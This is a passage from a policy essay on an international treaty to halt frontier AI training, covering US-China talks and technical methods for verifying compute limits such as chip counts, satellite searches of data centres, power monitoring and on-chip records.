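Members would also have a reason to cheat. Scher and colleagues believe that leaders who understood the danger would support a halt, and that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction should be enough to persuade them. But Hendrycks and colleagues warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of an AI if the alternative were to fall behind a rival. Both may be right about different leaders. A government that expects superintelligence to kill everyone gains nothing by building it in secret, but one that thinks it could stay in control might gain a great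 deal. That government could still be tempted to cheat even if inspections made it more likely to be caught.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan would rather invest in resilience, as the first section explained. They predict that restrictions on AI would have to keep expanding, and MIRI's treaty fits that prediction. It starts with large training runs and ends up restricting what people may teach.

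Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks, possibly including those with biological weapons, will remain much cheaper than any defence. Even where defenders could eventually win, as with software, attackers may have the advantage for a while. They add that a superintelligence could invent weapons that nobody has prepared for. The reply is convincing for some biological attacks. For software, its strength depends on whether defenders get the best models first, as Anthropic tried to arrange with Mythos.

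The deeper disagreement is about whether AI could soon escape human control. If it could, better hospital software would not be enough, and the treaty's burdens might be justified. Otherwise, the treaty would be a very burdensome way to prevent misuse. Much resilience work is worth doing in either case, and Scher and colleagues include shared protection of critical infrastructure in their plan for using the pause.

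### Washington and Beijing in late 2026

When they published their draft in 2025, Scher and colleagues acknowledged that neither the United States nor China was worried enough to stop developing AI. They proposed that the two countries start with smaller steps, such as a joint declaration and secure lines of communication between officials, and later notify each other before starting large training runs.

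The United States and China have since taken a step of this kind. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, Washington announced on 25 September that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. In its statement, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

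An incident channel could help prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, such as one country mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate cyberattack, but it would not limit training. The Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026) reports that Trump rejected restraints on the industry within days of the summit. Earlier that month, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, had called for global cooperation on the pace of development.

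By November the two governments disagreed about the American rule on rented computing. MIRI's draft treaty would require them to approve each other's training runs and let each other's inspectors into their data centres.

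## Verification: how states would check one another's chips

If the United States and China agreed to limit training, each would need to know how many AI chips the other had, where they were, what they were being used for and whether any were hidden. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out that a system of checks is only as strong as its weakest part, because a state that wants to cheat will do so where it is least likely to be caught. Perfect monitoring of declared data centres would achieve little if a state could keep a large one secret.

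### Counting chips

Chip accounting is a stock-take for a whole country or the whole world:

unaccounted chips = chips made − chips destroyed − chips found at declared sites

The count of new chips starts at the factory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says that fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced AI chips. From there, a chip goes to a packaging plant, a server maker and a data centre, and each company would record the serial numbers it received and passed on.

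Inspectors could compare records of chip production with sales of memory. Each Nvidia Blackwell needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so a packaging plant that received 8 million stacks should have made about a million Blackwells. If it reported only 900,000, it would have to show inspectors the scrap or unused memory that explained the difference.

At a data centre, inspectors can check a random sample of the declared chips. If 1 per cent of 10,000 declared chips are missing, checking for 300 of the 10,000 gives about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. If 5 per cent are missing, checking for 60 gives about the same chance. Cameras and guarded exits can keep the chips in place between visits, and checks that use signal delay to estimate a chip's location might eventually replace some visits.

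Chips sold before anyone kept such records are much harder to trace. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million to particular companies and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The rest belonged to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million unexplained. Even an error of 1 per cent in the total would be about 200,000 chips, ten times as many as Moonshot reportedly leases from Alibaba.

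Knowing a chip's owner doesn't reveal its location. Epoch traced only 15 per cent of the chips to specific buildings, although it looked only for large sites and relied on public information. Governments could require owners to declare where the rest are.

### Finding large data centres

An H100 draws roughly 1 to 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the server. That gives the following figures for whole sites, with the cooling equipment that Koopmanschap and Barten describe:

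| H100s at the site | Power | Typical cooling equipment |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 to 130 MW | Many cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers |
| 10,000 | 10 to 13 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers |
| 1,000 | 1 to 1.3 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | 0.1 to 0.13 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units |

Cooling equipment is the best clue in satellite images. Ten thousand H100s fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, and only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A small building with a row of cooling towers therefore stands out. A site with 1,000 chips looks much more ordinary, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container.

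The researcher Joshua Clymer tested a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. It recognised every site above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four below that size. This result fits the change in cooling equipment, though four sites are too few to establish an exact limit, and intelligence agencies may have better methods.

Heat and electricity use can support the images. Scher and Thiergart suggest using infrared satellites to look for buildings that stay at nearly the same temperature day and night because their chips run constantly. Electricity records show the same steady demand. But cryptocurrency mines, cold stores and some factories also use power around the clock, and the United States alone had 137 known cryptocurrency mines. Inspectors can use satellites without anyone's permission, but they need the local utility's cooperation to see electricity records.

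The number of possible sites grows quickly as the sites get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 study that estimated there were 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, few enough for inspectors to visit. The same study estimated that 10,000 to 30,000 were above 0.1 megawatts. Millions of ordinary businesses use about as much power as 100 chips.

Orders for servers and cooling equipment, building permits, and large payments can reveal a site to investigators before it opens. Smaller sites leave fewer of these traces because they need fewer suppliers and workers.

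Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detection gets much worse below about 10,000 H100s. If a state actively hides a site, they think other states can't rule out even one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Scher and Thiergart think searching for data centres may work if the limit is above about 50,000 chips. For anything smaller, they would rely mainly on tracking the chips.

The same building will also hold more computing power as chips improve. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that performance per watt rises about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, a 10-megawatt site could do about four times as much computing after three years without looking any different from above.

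### Electricity as a limit

Electricity can limit AI even where chips are plentiful. At 1.3 kilowatts each, the 20.2 million chips in Epoch's count would need 26 gigawatts, the output of about 26 large nuclear reactors. A company adding 100,000 H100s needs another 130 megawatts and can't run the chips until a utility or a new power station supplies that power. Baker and colleagues suggest that governments use energy policy, together with export controls, to keep AI chips in countries that cooperate.

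This limit applies mainly to the largest clusters. A cluster of H100s, each performing the 4 × 10^14 operations a second assumed earlier, would need about 700,000 chip-hours to reach 10^24 operations, the threshold for the main training ban in MIRI's draft treaty. That would take about 900 megawatt-hours of electricity, roughly what 85 American homes use in a year. Even the estimated training run for Kimi K3 would take only about 20 gigawatt-hours, which any national grid could supply without difficulty.

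Power consumption is more useful for checking a declared site. If the site draws far more power than its registered chips should need, it may contain unregistered ones. Inspectors can also confirm that chips are switched off. Barnett considers a shutdown a last resort if states can't agree on how to monitor the chips. It would be reliable, but owners would lose even the permitted uses of their chips.

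### What the chips are doing

Baker and colleagues propose that owners of large clusters confidentially declare the models, data and code they use. They describe six largely independent layers of checks on those declarations.

The first layer uses the chips themselves. A feature called secure boot lets a chip start only with approved software. That software could record which code, data and weights produced each result, and sign the record with a secret key stored in the chip. These records would give inspectors the most detail. But chipmakers have a mixed record of securing such features, and some hardware flaws can't be repaired after manufacture. Replacing 4 million flawed H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

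The second layer is network taps, separate devices that copy a random sample of the data passing between chips. Inspectors would check whether the sample matches the declared work. States could add taps to existing clusters, but the most thorough versions require new networking hardware. Both sides would also have to examine the devices, since a tap could be used to spy.

The third layer combines sensors, such as power meters, with repeats of some of the declared work:

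1. The developer regularly saves the model's weights and declares the data and code it used between saves.
2. Inspectors choose some of these intervals at random.
3. On computers that both sides trust, they load the weights from the start of an interval and repeat the training.
4. They compare the result with the weights that the developer saved at the end.
5. They use the sensor readings to check that the declared jobs account for nearly all the work the chips did.

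The results need to match only approximately, because chips may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. If a tenth of the intervals were false, repeating 30 would expose at least one about 96 per cent of the time. For a run with 1,000 equal intervals, this check would take 3 per cent of the original compute. A developer might still fabricate a record that passed the check, so inspectors would need further tests of the data and code.

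Small gaps in the accounting can hide a lot of computing. In a 30-day month, 10,000 H100s provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If inspectors can't explain 4 per cent of that, the missing time could supply about 4 × 10^23 operations. At that rate, a hidden training run would exceed the 10^24 limit in MIRI's draft treaty within three months, but would take 20 years to reach 10^26. Sensors of that accuracy could therefore support a ban on very large training runs, but not the treaty's lower limit.

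The trusted computers also have to protect the developer's secrets. The inspecting state would supply and guard the chips so it could trust the results. The inspected state would control everything that left the building so nobody could take the weights. The final report could be as short as "yes" or "no".

The other three layers rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence services. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors. If each had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94 per cent. For a team of 30, it would be 26 per cent. Real employees influence one another, and a government could choose loyal ones, so these figures only illustrate why team size matters. Baker and colleagues add that AI may reduce the number of people a project needs.

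The six layers are meant for clusters of thousands of chips running for several months, but MIRI's treaty requires monitoring above 16 H100s. Baker and colleagues think on-chip records and network taps might work for small-scale use of frontier models, but they doubt that sensors or staff reports would. Anyone who adopts the treaty's low limit would therefore have to rely on some of the least developed technology.

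### Telling training from inference

Training and inference differ most clearly in the traffic between chips. Ordinary training sends large bursts of data across the whole cluster after every step. In inference, each copy of a model runs on a small group of chips and exchanges mainly text with its users. Demand for inference also tends to rise and fall over the users' day, while a training run keeps its chips busy around the clock.

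Power readings reflect some of these patterns. Baker and colleagues think the readings may distinguish training from inference, but not permitted training from forbidden training. Scher and Thiergart expect that even distinguishing training from inference will be difficult if a state is trying to deceive the inspectors.

They are more hopeful about limiting the connections. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside. A link that carries 10 megabytes a second could send 2.5 million tokens a second, at 4 bytes each, but would take more than five hours to send one full 200-gigabyte update for the hypothetical 100-billion-parameter model. Inspectors could enforce such a limit without seeing any code.

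Low-communication methods such as DiLoCo weaken this check because they need far less traffic. Inspectors would have to set a much lower limit, which might slow services that handle pictures or video. The size of each group matters too, since 128 H100s could perform 10^24 operations by themselves in about seven and a half months.

Reinforcement learning makes training even harder to distinguish from inference. A model attempts many tasks, a program or another model grades the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful ones more likely. Producing the attempts is inference. If the developer trains on one attempt in ten, the model generates ten tokens for each one used in training. Generating a token takes 2 × N operations, where N is the number of parameters, and training on one takes another 6 × N. Inference therefore accounts for 20 of every 26 operations, or 77 per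 cent, and the chips doing it look much like chips that serve customers.

Another approach is to check whether the weights change. Inspectors could calculate a fingerprint of the declared model and later compare it with that of the model on the chips. The fingerprint is a short code that would almost certainly be different if even one weight changed. A match would show that the model had not been trained further, but not whether somebody had used its answers to train another one. The rules would also have to specify whether the attempts count as training, because counting only the updates would leave out most of the computation. Barnett warns that future methods might make it even less clear what counts as training.

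### What was ready in 2026

Scher and Thiergart estimated how long it would take to design and introduce each method:

| Method | State of development | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry, inspections and counts | Familiar methods that need an agreement | Less than 1 year |
| Satellite searches | In use | Less than 1 year |
| Joint monitoring of entrances | Precedent in arms control | Less than 2 years |
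| Sensors for chip activity | Simple sensors exist; the analysis is unfinished | 1 to 3 years |
| Protected computing inside chips | On sale, but probably not secure against states | 1 to 4 years |
| Location checks by signal delay | Simple in principle; key security is uncertain | 2 to 4 years |
| Sealed control processor beside each chip | Design under research | 2 to 5 years |

The sealed processor in the last row would monitor an AI chip and could disable it if someone broke the rules or opened the case. Networks of tamper-proof chips that block forbidden work, and neutral data centres that rival states build and guard together, are still only ideas.

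Scher and Thiergart had little confidence in their estimates and assumed an effort like the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Governments have made no such effort since the report came out in November 2024, so the estimated times have not simply shrunk by two years. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* found even wider disagreement about verification hardware. The most optimistic experts expected large-scale production within two years for tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic thought it impossible.

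Programmers have released an early, limited system that certifies how a model produced its results, and the UK AI Security Institute has used protected computing in a trial of confidential safety tests with Anthropic. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a newsletter article in favour of verification, describes a growing field working on components and pilots. But Koopmanschap and Barten wrote in July 2026 that the methods for monitoring declared chips and tracking new ones still had unsolved problems.

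A lack of funding may be one reason. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants for the sealed processors in 2024, and expected another $2 million to $10 million for a broader group of hardware projects in 2025. Together, these sums total less than the optimists' estimate. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) argues that early research and policy changes would make a later agreement cheaper and less of a security risk. States that wait to start this work until they have signed a treaty would have to begin with inspectors, registries and informants.

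### What nuclear inspections can teach

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) compares records of nuclear material with what its inspectors find. It also uses sealed cameras and, while a plant is being built, checks that it has no hidden rooms or pipes. These methods could all work in data centres. Rivals can sometimes agree to share the locations of sensitive sites, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with their nuclear bases during the Cold War.

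Accounting has limits for both nuclear material and chips. If a plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, 80 kilograms could go missing each year unnoticed, ten times the amount that the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. Chips are easier to account for because inspectors can count them individually and read their serial numbers. Chips also become obsolete within years, while plutonium remains usable for far longer.

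Other differences favour a state that cheats. Enriching uranium leaves particles that inspectors can find on surfaces years later, but a chip that has trained a forbidden model may keep no trace of it. Both technologies have peaceful uses, but inspectors can measure the difference between the uranium used in most power stations, which is enriched to less than 5 per cent, and the uranium used in weapons, which is normally enriched to about 90 per cent. The same AI chip can train a medical model one day and a forbidden one the next without any physical change. Even if inspectors recovered every chip from a secret site, that would not prove that no copy of the model survived.

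Secrecy is also a bigger obstacle for AI inspections than for nuclear ones. An inspector who weighs uranium at a civilian plant learns little that a competitor could use, but one who checks a training run may need evidence about the weights, code and data, which are an AI company's most valuable secrets. Protected computing and jointly guarded buildings are meant to solve this, but the UN board doubts that the protection in current chips would withstand every state.

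Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors at the IAEA have often learned of violations from national intelligence services. An AI inspectorate would probably depend on these services even more, because its own methods for finding hidden sites would be weaker than the IAEA's.

### How much computing could stay hidden

If Koopmanschap and Barten are right about how many chips would remain untraced, accounting would limit a state to hiding roughly a million. That limit is plausible given Epoch AI's estimate that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million chips into China in 2025. But untraced chips have many owners, and a single site with a million H100s would need 1.3 gigawatts, which would be hard to conceal. A hidden site with about 10,000 chips is much more plausible, though a determined state might manage more.

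The table shows what hidden H100s could do at 4 × 10^14 operations a second each. The last column assumes 20 chips for each copy of K3, just enough to hold its released file:

| Hidden H100s | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time to train a model like K3 | Time for 10^26 FLOP | Copies of K3 they could run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 1.7 years | 8 years | 50 |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 2 months | 9.5 months | 500 |
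| 100,000 | 7 hours | 6 days | 1 month | 5,000 |

These times assume that training goes smoothly, and 8-bit arithmetic could nearly halve them. A site with 10,000 H100s could break MIRI's ban in three days, probably before anyone outside noticed. But a single run of 10^24 operations would produce a much weaker model than K3, which anyone can already download. A site that keeps training is a greater danger, because in a year it could perform almost six times as many operations as K3's training is estimated to have used, and better training methods would make each operation more effective.

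Two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten examined would ban training only above 10^27 FLOP. The same 10,000 chips would need almost eight years to reach that limit. Inspectors would be much more likely to catch a violation, but the higher limit would allow far more capable models. A lower limit leaves a larger margin of safety if some training goes undetected.

A run of several months would at least give informants and intelligence services time to find the site. The site's operators would have to keep paying for 13 megawatts of electricity, replacing broken parts and trusting everyone who worked there.
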